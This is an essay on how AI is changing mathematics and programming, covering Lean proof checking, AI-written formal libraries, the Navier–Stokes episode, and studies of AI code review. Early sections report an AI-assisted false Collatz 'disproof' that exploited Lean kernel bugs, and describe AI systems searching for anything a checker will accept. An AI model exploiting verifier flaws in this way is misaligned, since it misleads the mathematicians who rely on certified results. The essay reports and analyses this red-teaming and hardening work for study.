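Lean code can write and run other code while it builds a proof. This metaprogramming has many legitimate uses, but Tao's February warning about extra axioms also covered malicious ones. Comparator guards against these by sending the finished proof through the kernel again rather than relying on the submitter's own run.

Some failures can happen without malice. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* is a checklist for people who think they have a verified proof. One of its questions is whether Lean compiles the file containing the main theorem. A project can build without errors because the build leaves that file out.

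A wrong statement is harder to catch, because Lean is right to accept the proof. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, give an example from AutoIP, a library that AI agents wrote for them. The lemma is that if $U$ and $V$ are subspaces, $U$ has finite dimension and $\dim U < \dim V$, then $V$ contains a nonzero vector perpendicular to everything in $U$. The agents measured dimension with a Mathlib function that returns a whole number, and returns 0 when the dimension is infinite. For an infinite-dimensional $V$ the condition therefore became $\dim U < 0$, which is never true, so the theorem Lean certified was correct but did not cover the infinite-dimensional case.

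AutoIP automatically tests for statements whose conditions can never hold, but this one would have passed because its conditions hold for some finite-dimensional spaces. Only a reader who knew about the 0 would have noticed the problem.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 the kernel itself accepted a false proof. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves even whole numbers and replaces each odd number $n$ with $3n + 1$. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

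On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It had no missing steps, and both Lean and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel dropped unused parameters from certain complicated definitions, and so never checked what the author had put there. Putting something meaningless in that position made it possible to derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" the conjecture too. Nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both bugs.

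Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short example and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready within an hour and released it the same day. The release notes (Lean, 2026) confirm that the bug could be exploited even through Comparator. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week earlier, after Jeremy Chen reported it, so anyone with an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have had a second kernel that rejected the proof.

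Reports that the disproof exploited bugs in the checkers are therefore accurate. The fault was in the software, not the logic it implements, and triggering it required code that bypassed Lean's usual front-end checks. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found similar bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle.

More bugs were found in the same months. Patrick Hulin had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find one, which the developers fixed on 22 July, though according to Lean's notes Comparator would have caught its misuse. The Lean release of 10 August fixed several more, including another that could have got past Comparator. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that a later version, 4.34.0, fixed three bugs that OpenAI had found by having AI attack the system. Palomar now requires version 4.35.0-rc2 or later, so new submissions benefit from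 all these fixes.

A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs. The risk comes from an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept, and it can look for weaknesses in several checkers at once. Extra kernels help most when different people have written them from scratch. Lean4lean, another checker, shared the Collatz bug because that part of its design was copied from the official kernel.

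### Tau Ceti's review and Mathlib's

Tau Ceti is the closest thing to the rough library Tao proposed. People write its roadmaps, which set out the areas of mathematics to formalize and the plan for each. AI agents write all the code and review one another's contributions. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating the project with academic and industry groups, and anyone may reuse the results.

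Tau Ceti grew very quickly. *Lean Census* counts 6.5 million lines in it, compared with 2.36 million in Mathlib. Tau Ceti has about 366,000 theorems, definitions and similar items and Mathlib has about 254,000, so Tau Ceti uses about 18 lines per item and Mathlib about 9.

In Mathlib, volunteers judge both whether a statement is right and whether the proof is good enough to keep. Clason and colleagues describe this process as slow. Tau Ceti's AI reviewers instead follow rubrics that people write and update. The rubrics include checks for wrong formalizations and for statements that are true only because their conditions can never hold, as well as criteria such as naming, generality and reuse. A reviewer can approve a contribution, ask for changes or block it.

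AI reviewers don't apply such rubrics consistently. Clason and colleagues adapted Tau Ceti's code-quality rubrics to AutoIP and had GPT-5.6 Sol review the library, which raised about 300 objections. Claude Opus 5, which had written the code, accepted slightly more than half and revised the library. When a new session of Claude Opus 5 reviewed the revised code under the same rubrics, it raised more than 450 new objections. Tau Ceti reviews one contribution at a time, so its reviews may be more consistent.

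AI reviews were more stable on the narrower question of whether formal and informal statements matched. Claude Opus 5 initially flagged 17 of AutoIP's 224 items. After the mathematicians reorganized the library so that each statement had its own file, three rounds of review by a newer model found one mismatch in total. That is encouraging, but the model could have made the same mistake in all three rounds. The mathematicians therefore check for themselves that the statements match, and use Lean to check the proofs. By early November they had checked the statements of 25 of the 51 main theorems they had stated in Lean.

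Another collection, Lean Pool, gathers finished formalizations from elsewhere. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) reports 211 projects and 18 contributors. AI agents keep the projects working as Lean changes. When the archive moved to Lean 4.34.0, 97 of the 191 projects it then held stopped compiling. A Palomar snapshot remains good evidence that a theorem is true, but new work can't easily build on it unless someone maintains the code. Lean Pool gives priority to projects that Palomar has accepted.

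| Library | Lines of Lean | Who writes the code | Who checks the statements | Who judges the proofs' quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.4 million | People, sometimes with AI help | Volunteers | Volunteers |
| AutoIP | 22,000, plus tests | AI agents | The mathematicians who run it, with AI help | Nobody has to |
| Tau Ceti | 6.5 million | AI agents | AI reviewers | AI reviewers |
| Lean Pool | 3.2 million | People (70 projects), AI (102) or both (39) | Mostly AI reviewers | Mostly AI reviewers |

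### Whether people refine the output

People can report problems in Tau Ceti's code, but AI agents make the repairs. The project's founders regard curation and understanding as human work that belongs in libraries such as Mathlib. They won't send material to Mathlib themselves, but they invite Mathlib's contributors to take and rewrite whatever they want.

There is little evidence that people are accepting this invitation. In late August the *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, listed nine packages that depended on the library, including Lean Pool, a test suite from Lean's own developers, and two versions of the same algebra project. People can use a library without improving it, and these users were mostly close to the project. Some of the code is also hard to reuse. About 14 percent of Tau Ceti's items are private, compared with 1 percent of Mathlib's, and other files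 can't use a private item unless someone edits the code first.

Human code can be just as untidy in some ways. For each theorem, Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs has an average of 0.89 intermediate facts that nothing else can use. That matches Tau Ceti's average and is about four times the average in Mathlib itself. But the archive has few private items.

Lean Pool has a clearer record of improvements. In one change, contributors shortened its proofs by 12,515 lines, although the archive then took about 5 percent longer to compile, and shorter proofs are not necessarily easier to follow. Ilin cautions that the record shows who submitted a change but does not show how much of it that person's AI agents wrote.

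AutoIP is a better example of people refining machine output. Its mathematicians found the agents' output hard to check and had the agents restructure it several times. They also approve or reject the agents' choice of definitions. But they improved the statements and organization that readers see, and deliberately ignored the proofs. If most refinement takes this form, people will be able to navigate and trust the libraries, but the ideas in the proofs will remain hard to find.

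People have also begun, on a small scale, to add machine-made results to ordinary reference works. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Tom, 2026), a message to contributors to the online encyclopedia of number sequences, Tom thanks Michael De Vlieger for starting to record machine-proved conjectures in the relevant entries. De Vlieger had only Lean files and short proof sketches, which made precise citation difficult. Tom had since put fuller proofs in ordinary language online, which made the results easier to reuse.

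### Contests with checkable answers

The Equational Theories Project, Tao's collaboration to settle 22 million questions in algebra, is still the best example of a large problem set with machine-checked answers. One of its questions, which Tao gives in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), on What's new, shows why such problems suit machines. Suppose an operation $*$ satisfies

$$x * (y * z) = (z * w) * w$$

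for all $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$. Does it follow that $x * (y * x) = (x * y) * z$ for all $x$, $y$ and $z$?

The first law doesn't imply the second, as an example with five elements shows. Call the elements $e$, $u$, $v$, $p$ and $q$, and let $u * u = p$ and $p * v = q$, with every other product equal to $e$. Both sides of the first law then always equal $e$. The second law fails when $x = y = u$ and $z = v$, because the left side is $u * p = e$ and the right side is $p * v = q$. Finding the example takes some thought, but a computer can check the first law by trying all $5^4 = 625$ choices of $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$.

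In March 2026 Tao and Damek Davis turned these results into a contest run by the SAIR Foundation (the Foundation for Science and AI Research). SAIR supplies the computing, and Tao sits on its board. It says its competitions aim to make data, benchmarks, tools and models openly available. Contestants had to condense the project's findings into a "cheat sheet" of at most 10 kilobytes, a few pages of text. On their own, small, cheap AI models answered about half of the true-or-false questions correctly, no better than guessing. With an early cheat sheet they reached 55 to 60 percent. Contestants could practise on 1,200 public problems, and the organizers scored the entries on private ones.

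The best 1,000 entries were to go on to a harder stage. According to SAIR's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* page, every answer in that stage needs either a Lean proof or a finite counterexample like the one above, and a program judges it. No referee has to read the answers, so the number of entries hardly matters.

The cheat-sheet contest comes close to rewarding people for refining machine output. The 22 million answers already existed, and the contest gave credit for short, readable explanations of how to get them. Tao hoped that the winning entries would capture the most productive techniques. But the score measures how much a cheat sheet helps a cheap AI model, so it is another proxy subject to Goodhart's law. A list of shortcuts that happen to work could win without teaching anyone much algebra. SAIR could check by giving the winning sheets to students and testing them on new problems.

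### Credit for the second proof

The main objection to all these projects is that nobody gains much by tidying a proof that already exists, an incentive gap that Tao himself described.

Palomar offers a modest remedy. Each entry has a permanent number that papers can cite, and its form names the authors and has room for other contributors. Palomar also has a category for new proofs of known results, so someone who finds a cleaner argument can register it separately. Lean Pool similarly keeps the original authors' names on the work it imports.

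Tau Ceti instead tries to leave credit for others. Its founders aim only for code that is correct, formal and reusable, and they ask people not to let it deter them from writing a better version. If someone registers a credible plan to formalize recent research, Tau Ceti will keep that research off its roadmaps. It won't wait in the same way for basic material, but it gives students special protection and offers to delete code that gets in the way of their projects. This thoughtful policy removes one reason not to start a project, but it can't make a hiring committee value the better version.

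Human formalization faces a similar difficulty. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (Tan, 2026) describes a project completed without language models. The work uncovered many errors and omissions in the original paper, but only a few of the project's lemmas went into Mathlib. Preparing code for a shared library is extra work, whoever wrote it, and Tan discusses the tension between doing that work and leaving lemmas where they are.

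Mathematical Discourse is a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks. Tao lists it with Mathlib, Palomar and the SAIR competitions as an example of new infrastructure, but it is built for people. A reviewed talk would be good evidence that an author meets Tao's expert-talk rule, and it would give someone who explains a machine's proof a publication. The reviewers would have to be experts, though, so the journal would compete with others for their scarce time.

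The objection therefore still mostly holds, because universities decide on jobs and promotions, and so far the projects have only given them something better to count.

### What would show that journals benefit

Because of induced demand, rapid growth in a registry or library doesn't show that it takes work away from journals. Both Palomar entries described above belong to papers, so in those cases registration didn't replace a paper. Two entries are weak evidence, especially since formalizations without a paper are harder to find.

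The simplest way to test whether separate routes relieve journals would be to ask people who register a proof whether they would otherwise have sent it to a journal, and whether they still intend to. Journals could also compare the growth of AI-written submissions in fields that Mathlib and Tau Ceti cover well with growth in fields the two barely cover. If the separate routes relieve journals, growth should be slower in the well-covered fields.

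Even if submissions don't fall, each one might take less time to referee. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a month and referees spend 20 hours on each, or 2,000 hours in all. If a Palomar entry lets them skip the line-by-line check and finish in 12 hours, the journal can take up to 166 papers a month without increasing their total hours. At 200 papers, they would work 2,400 hours. To measure the saving, a journal could tell only a random half of its referees that a paper has a registered proof, and ask all of them to record their hours. It would also need to look at the reports, since referees who trust the certificate might not read the argument closely enough to say what is new in it.

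## What fast solutions do to open problems, training and credit

Separate routes for machine-made proofs could save referees and readers time, but they do little for people looking for something to prove. In September 2026 Tao and other mathematicians warned that AI was damaging the part of mathematics he wants to keep walkable. The evidence in mathematics covers a few months and consists mainly of what individual mathematicians have seen or heard, whereas Baum-Snow had 40 years of population figures to measure how highways affected city centres.

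### Whether good problems can run out

On 8 September Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that people are now using up good open problems without renewing the supply. He compared the situation to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as working out the $10^{10^{10}}$th digit of pi, but most possible problems aren't worth much attention, because they show no sign of leading to other questions or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from the attempt.

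Baker's *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* quotes Tao's explanation that pure mathematicians pose problems because past efforts to solve such problems have developed the field, and seldom because they badly want the answer. An AI solution that comes too early, especially without a record of how the system found it, can therefore do more harm than good. Two days after the Mastodon post, Tao (2026) listed new targets among the things people lose when AI tools go straight to the answer. On this view, people find good new problems largely through their work on existing ones.

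People also need a sense of which problems are difficult. In the same 8 September thread, Tao (2026) wrote that AI tools have reduced the differences in difficulty between problems in many areas, which makes promising new problems hard to find. The boundary between what AI can and can't solve is unclear, partly because the technology changes quickly and partly because AI companies don't disclose their failures. Tao wrote in his October slides that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing, and he does not think mathematics is nearly finished.

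Baker is less worried about the supply of problems. He has dozens in his notebooks that public AI models cannot solve, and he expects to think of harder ones fairly easily if the models ever solve those. Other sciences also supply problems. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, says that many of the questions he hears from biologists need new mathematics. Attempts to understand how gene frequencies drift, for example, helped motivate new classes of random processes. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, says that many successful theories in physics still lack a rigorous foundation and that AI could make it practical to supply one.

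Solved problems can lead to new ones too. The Jacobian counterexample prompted a general construction and new theorems within four months. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof relies on an external force, which leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one. But people have to study a solution before they can see what to ask next, so the supply of open problems is most at risk where solutions arrive faster than people study them.

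Solutions to problems on the Erdős Problems site now arrive faster. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month, though some of these changes only recorded old proofs. Around the start of 2026, nearly 50 more changed in roughly two months, or about 25 a month. These figures don't count good new problems, so they can't show that the stock of open problems is shrinking. Losing the minor problems may even help, and Quanta Magazine quotes the hope that it will leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

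If depletion is real, one response would be to reserve some problems for people for a few years. This is an inference from Tao's argument, not a proposal in his posts. Tau Ceti already does something similar for people who register a plan to formalize recent research. A public list of protected problems would be harder to defend, because every AI company could also use it to find targets. Publishing failures would be easier. AGMAI has already asked companies for a count of their failures, and in his Congress essay Tao wants new venues for negative and partial results.

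### The Navier–Stokes episode

Tao also wrote on 8 September that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can trigger a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. OpenAI described such an effort in an announcement the same day.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. The prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Its official formulation has four versions, and proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that they can break down. The Euler equations leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a flow, and mathematicians widely regard them as a step towards the prize problem.

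Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed an approach called forcing, which uses a carefully chosen external force to drive the fluid towards breakdown. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were using it on the Euler equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the dates below, except for 7 September, which comes from Buckmaster.

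| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems have fallen, and sets its new model to work on all the open ones |
| 5 September | The agents reach a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first of them started |
| 6 September | OpenAI has a Lean-checked proof and contacts Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge release their Euler result, and Buckmaster publishes a statement about OpenAI's conduct |
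| 8 September | OpenAI announces its proof |

OpenAI disclosed a good deal about its method. It gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. It also set easier problems, including the Euler equations without an external force, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. It periodically used its Codex tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments a model writes. In the resulting proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest and creates a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its total energy stays finite.

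The rumour was wrong, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with an external force, which is not a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI says it learned this only when it contacted them to offer a joint announcement, and it recognizes that they solved the forced Euler problem first.

The two sides disagree about what else reached OpenAI. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged the company had heard of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the pair's work had influenced the proof and said the model had solved its Euler problem in a totally different way. Howlett notes that the full Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method to the pair's, and that OpenAI developed it after the date when Buckmaster says the company had heard of their progress.

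The similarity is weak evidence of a leak. The European Mathematical Society points out that the proof closely follows a strategy suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found the approach in published papers, and the timing is consistent with either that or a leak.

The pair had used OpenAI's products, which raises a further question about their data. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from their use helped improve its models, but can't rule this out. Buckmaster sees a conflict of interest because AI companies hold mathematicians' unpublished notes and grant applications while competing with them using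 models that the public can't use. One adaptation, again an inference, would be a contract that bars a company from training on unpublished mathematics. The model licences for AI training that the Leiden drafters propose could be a starting point.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had less time to explain their work, and Willison (2026) describes the version they released as hastily published. This matches Tao's warning about projects that can't reach their full potential. An effort on this scale costs millions of dollars by the estimate Buckmaster cites, more than the $1 million prize, so few rumours will prompt one at that cost. But Buckmaster expects costs to fall, and less famous problems are already far cheaper to attack.

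A notice period might have helped. This rule, which is also an inference, would require a company that heard of a human project to contact the researchers and give them a few months before publishing. OpenAI did offer to coordinate its release, but only after it had a proof. The rule would have been difficult to apply on 1 September, because the company says it did not yet know whose work had prompted the rumour. It could have announced that it was attempting the problem, but this might have led competitors to try it too. Notice before publication is more practical than notice before starting, because a company that has a proof knows what it has proved and can ask specialists who else is close.

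### Whether mathematicians will stop sharing

Tao fears that researchers will respond by keeping promising directions to themselves, which would reverse centuries of open science. Auffinger suspects that mathematicians could share ideas freely because a proof took enormous effort even for someone who had the full outline. If AI greatly reduces that effort while the rules of credit stay the same, telling a colleague about a promising idea becomes riskier.

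He already sees signs of this. Some colleagues have told him they will no longer post on arXiv, while trainees have rushed papers online for fear that others would quickly carry out strategies outlined in earlier work. Auffinger has begun to advise his students to be extra careful about sharing unfinished work. Because some people post less and others post sooner, a count of arXiv papers might not reveal either change. A better test would be whether papers and talks include fewer open questions and unfinished strategies than they did before September.

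The newsletter Silicon Reckoner quotes the philosopher Fenner Tanswell imagining a worst case in which rival companies' agents quickly finish any open project, so people can no longer contribute to collective ones. Polymath and similar collaborations would be the most exposed because they depend on working in public.

A simple model shows when secrecy pays. Suppose a researcher has a chance $s$ of solving a problem alone, and colleagues' suggestions would raise it to $s + h$. If the researcher shares the idea, there is a chance $q$ that someone with an AI system finishes first and takes all the credit. Sharing is then worthwhile only if

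$$(1-q)(s+h) > s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{h}{s+h}.$$

With $s = 0.4$ and $h = 0.2$, the researcher should share if the risk is below one in three. When the work is nearly done, so that $s = 0.8$ and $h = 0.1$, the limit falls to one in nine. Secrecy should therefore appear first in projects close to completion.

Partial credit for sharing an idea changes the result. Suppose the person who shared it receives a fraction $c$ of the full credit even when someone else finishes the proof. Sharing is then the better choice if $(1-q)(s+h) + qc > s$. In the first example, if the risk rises to one in two, sharing is still the better choice as long as that person receives more than a fifth of the credit ($c > 0.2$).

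In the model, a secret project is safe. But OpenAI gave its AI model about 4,000 problems before its October release, so a company may solve a known problem without hearing any rumour of the project. If secrecy doesn't lower that risk, the researcher might as well share the project and get help. Secrecy best protects new questions and new methods, which are what Tao most wants people to share.

Auffinger looks to biology for a remedy. During the Human Genome Project, researchers adopted the Bermuda Principles, which called for the rapid public release of sequence data. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement was meant to balance that openness with recognition for the people who produced the data, and it gave responsibilities to producers, users and funding agencies. Auffinger says he doesn't know what the right equivalent for mathematics would be. A research strategy is harder to define than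 a DNA sequence, but a dated note or recorded talk could establish who suggested it. Anyone who used the strategy, including a company, would then have to cite it.

### Learning with and without the tools

Even with enough problems and open discussion, people still have to learn to solve them. The most hopeful example so far is Rado Kirov's progress with Lean, which Tao took as a sign that AI tools can deepen understanding. After months of learning by hand, Kirov spent a weekend working with Claude Code and needed only a few hours of active work. In the post describing that weekend, Tao was particularly interested in Kirov's instructions to the tool, which asked for code in his preferred style as well as solutions to the exercises.

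In *Navigating the AI Crisis*, Aougab (2026) advises students, mostly graduate students, without telling them to use or avoid AI. Some students have told Aougab that their advisers want them to abandon the old ways of studying and adapt completely to AI. Aougab thinks this is as misguided as it would have been to stop teaching integration when the program Mathematica came out. Aougab can't remember ever needing to solve a differential equation exactly in research, but found that the practice helped anyway. Aougab recommends that students keep reading the standard texts and struggling with exercises, alone and in groups. Aougab also recommends that they learn what AI can do in their field, because the experts who judge them may soon place little value on work that a machine does easily.

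Kirov's experience fits this advice. The months of practice came first and probably explain why Kirov knew what style to ask for. Kirov was also working through a textbook, where someone had already chosen the exercises for their teaching value, while a doctoral student has to learn to choose problems as well.

Aougab wants students to practise explaining mathematics to each other, for example by running informal seminars and writing up lecture notes. Aougab also thinks mathematicians are partly to blame for AI's appeal. MathOverflow has a reputation, especially among younger people, for scolding anyone whose question is too basic, whereas a chatbot will answer politely. If Aougab is right, some students avoid discussing mathematics with other people because those people make it unpleasant, and restricting AI would not bring them back.

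Motivation is a separate problem from skill. In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, Ranade (2026) recalls a student who came to office hours the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement and asked for "some therapy". Another student had lost the will to make any effort because models could do everything from a prompt. Limiting AI in coursework can make students practise but can't give them a reason to want to, particularly when Tsimerman, a leading mathematician, has stopped taking graduate students.

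These accounts are weak evidence. Kirov is one self-taught volunteer, Ranade describes two students who chose to talk about their worries, and Aougab claims no special expertise beyond being a mathematician who cares about students. None of them compares people who trained with AI to similar people who trained without it. A department could make that comparison by letting half of a first-year graduate class use AI for exercises and giving everyone the same oral examination at the end of the year. It would also need to record who left, since students who lost motivation might leave before their marks fell.

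There is still little formal policy on graduate training. Tao noted in February that AI had already revived the in-person class exam. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026), Tao quotes the announcement of an October report by the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which names education and skills among the priorities for the profession. Naming them as priorities does not set a rule for how a doctoral student may use AI in a thesis.

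### Credit for work after the first proof

Students and their advisers also respond to what the profession rewards. Bessis calls the present system a "theorem economy", in which standing depends on being first to prove something. In private, he writes, mathematicians complain about this obsession with priority and say that teaching helps them understand their own subject. They also know that much of the hard work is making sense of results already proved. In public they keep to an honour code of proving theorems and saying little else. Bessis calls this "Hardy's curse", after G. H. Hardy, who dismissed exposition as work for second-rate minds. He thinks only Fields Medal winners are free to dissent, as William Thurston did.

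Sanderson gives an example that supports Bessis. Timothy Gowers spent roughly half his working time for about five years editing the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide in which experts introduce their fields. He said that Fields medallists feel freer to take on such work, and that without the medal he probably wouldn't have been offered the job.

AI weakens the case for the theorem economy, because a theorem no longer shows that its author understands anything new. Tao cites Bessis to support his own call to move prestige from first proofs to digestion.

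Committees favor theorems partly because theorems are easy to count. Sanderson therefore tries to make the "motivated explanation" definite enough to reward. Such an explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves, whereas a proof can begin with the definition. It can also start from a natural idea that turns out to be wrong and then repair it. A reviewer can check whether it is clear where each new idea came from. Sanderson accepts that this test will never be as definite as a check in Lean, and he admits an obvious bias, since he makes explanatory videos for a living.

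AI can also write explanations, so a committee that gave credit by counting them would have the same problem it has with theorems. It would instead have to read a few closely or question the author in person. Weinreich's co-ownership proposal depends on such questioning.

So far there are many more proposals than changed rules. OpenAI might have tested the rules of one major prize by claiming the $1 million for Navier–Stokes, but it said it did not intend to. Editorial boards have come closest to changing their practice. Baker, who sits on several, sees a consensus emerging that journals should judge a paper mainly by the quality of its mathematics and not by how much AI contributed to it.

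Under that consensus, first proofs would remain as valuable as before but become less informative about the people who submit them. Hiring and tenure committees have long treated publication in a prestigious journal as evidence of an author's ability. Baker observes that if journals stop asking how much of a paper is the author's own work, somebody else will have to decide whether that matters. Departments commonly ask job candidates to give a talk, so they could start by questioning candidates in depth about one result, regardless of which person or AI proved it first.

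## Whether the comparison fits programming

The Decoder said that Tao's comparison could apply to coding but gave no argument for this. The idea can be tested, because programmers have better records than mathematicians of how AI is affecting their work. Code repositories log every change, who proposed it and who approved it.

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a "pull request". In code review, a colleague reads it, asks for corrections, and eventually approves or rejects it. Approved changes are "merged" into the program. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may use, often depend on volunteer maintainers for this work. In the comparison, AI tools that write code would be the cars, and code review and volunteer maintenance would be the old streets. Like refereeing, code review does more than catch errors. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review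 Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists sharing knowledge and keeping a team aware of its members' work among the goals of code review.

Programming had infrastructure suited to machines, the equivalent of roads for cars, well before mathematics did. Programmers have long written automated tests, which run code on chosen inputs and check whether the results are right. An AI tool can write a change, run the tests and try again without taking up anyone's time. Formal verification goes further by proving that code behaves correctly on every input of a given kind.

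### Twice the output and twice the reviewing

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. To allow for company-wide trends, it subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

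Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer began using AI and kept rising with practice, to about 1.5 times its earlier level under strict controls. The company as a whole nearly doubled its output in the tenth month, by which time it was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. Anthropic similarly reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions. Such shares don't measure how much more code a company produces, so the before-and-after comparison is more useful.

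The added pull requests were larger than before and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The extra work fell on reviewers, each of whom handled about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the company did not undo or repair merged changes more often. It avoided the equivalent of a traffic jam partly by letting software do the reviewing. Journals could do the same only by giving up the human reading that Tao wants from referees.

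The gains were also concentrated in newer codebases and barely present in the oldest ones. This fits Tao's picture of fast vehicles on old streets, although the developers working on old code may have differed in other ways. The company placed no limits on AI use and its managers strongly encouraged it, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. Because developers chose when to start using AI, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

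Other estimates vary widely. He and his colleagues cite controlled experiments in which AI made programmers 21 to 56 percent faster on isolated tasks, and a field study in which it made experienced open-source developers 19 percent slower. These studies mostly tested older tools.

More merged code doesn't necessarily reach users sooner. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, covering more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, and their average pull request was 154 percent larger. If both figures describe the same pull requests, these teams merged about five times as much changed code ($1.98 \times 2.54 \approx 5$). Review time rose by 91 percent and the number of bugs by 9 percent. But companies did not release software more often,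 deliver a change faster or have fewer releases fail. The queue example would lead us to expect this if review limited delivery, but the figures come from a vendor and cannot show that AI caused the differences.

Evidence on defects is more reassuring. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five AI coding agents with human programmers in popular open-source projects. The agents' pull requests were no more likely to contain warning signs of security problems, and they needed no more follow-up work per line. The agents differed from each other much more than they differed, on average, from people. The odds that a project would later undo a change ranged from 0.5 times a common baseline for the best agent to 1.31 times for the worst. People may have given the agents easier and better-defined tasks, so the results do not show that agents would do as well on every task. But they suggest that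 the main burden on maintainers is the volume of code rather than its faults.

### When AI reviewers bring more traffic

We don't yet know whether mathematicians would submit more papers if journals added referees, but programming offers some evidence on a similar question. In 2025 GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, introduced an AI reviewer called Copilot Reviewer. Xu, Medappa and Tunc treated its introduction as a natural experiment in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). They found that projects that adopted it handled human contributions more efficiently, but also received sharply more pull requests, and their maintainers' workload grew.

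This looks like induced demand, but people also contributed less over time while the increase in pull requests from bots persisted, which matters for Tao's argument. If bots crowded people out, the project became less walkable even though it was busier. But people may instead have handed their work to the bots, in which case the same people were still contributing by other means.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds, from 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, that programmers adopted only 16.6 percent of the changes AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers. The AI suggestions they did adopt made the code longer and more complex. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding, also from 278,790 conversations, that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human code. It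 also cites evidence that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review.

Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026, after interviewing 24 of the developers' colleagues. Developers who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up. Those with the worst backlogs may have been the most likely to try it, so the survey doesn't show that AI reviewers are useless, but it suggests that installing one isn't enough to solve the problem.

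The survey also covered side effects of AI like those Tao describes in mathematics. Half of those who answered agreed that code review had become less valuable for learning new ways to program, and 28 percent disagreed. 71 percent said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters, such as a change's purpose and how it fits the design, and 14 percent disagreed. These answers are opinions, and only about 9 percent of the people invited took part.

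### Rules for code that nobody has read

Reviewers in the interviews complained about authors who did not take responsibility for code their tools had written. Volunteers on the Erdős site had the same complaint about people who submitted proofs without checking them. The two remedies developers rated most helpful were having organizations support review more and having authors do more of the work before submitting. Newman and colleagues recommend, for example, requiring authors to go through rounds of AI review first. Tao's expert-talk rule also puts this work on authors, but it requires them to understand the result as well as clean it up.

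Some organizations have stricter rules, which conflict with one another. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, and from OWASP, a nonprofit concerned with software security, require a person to review every pull request. The stated reasons are security and the need for someone to be responsible. At the company StrongDM, instructions for AI agents state that people must not review code, which in Tao's comparison resembles a motorway closed to pedestrians.

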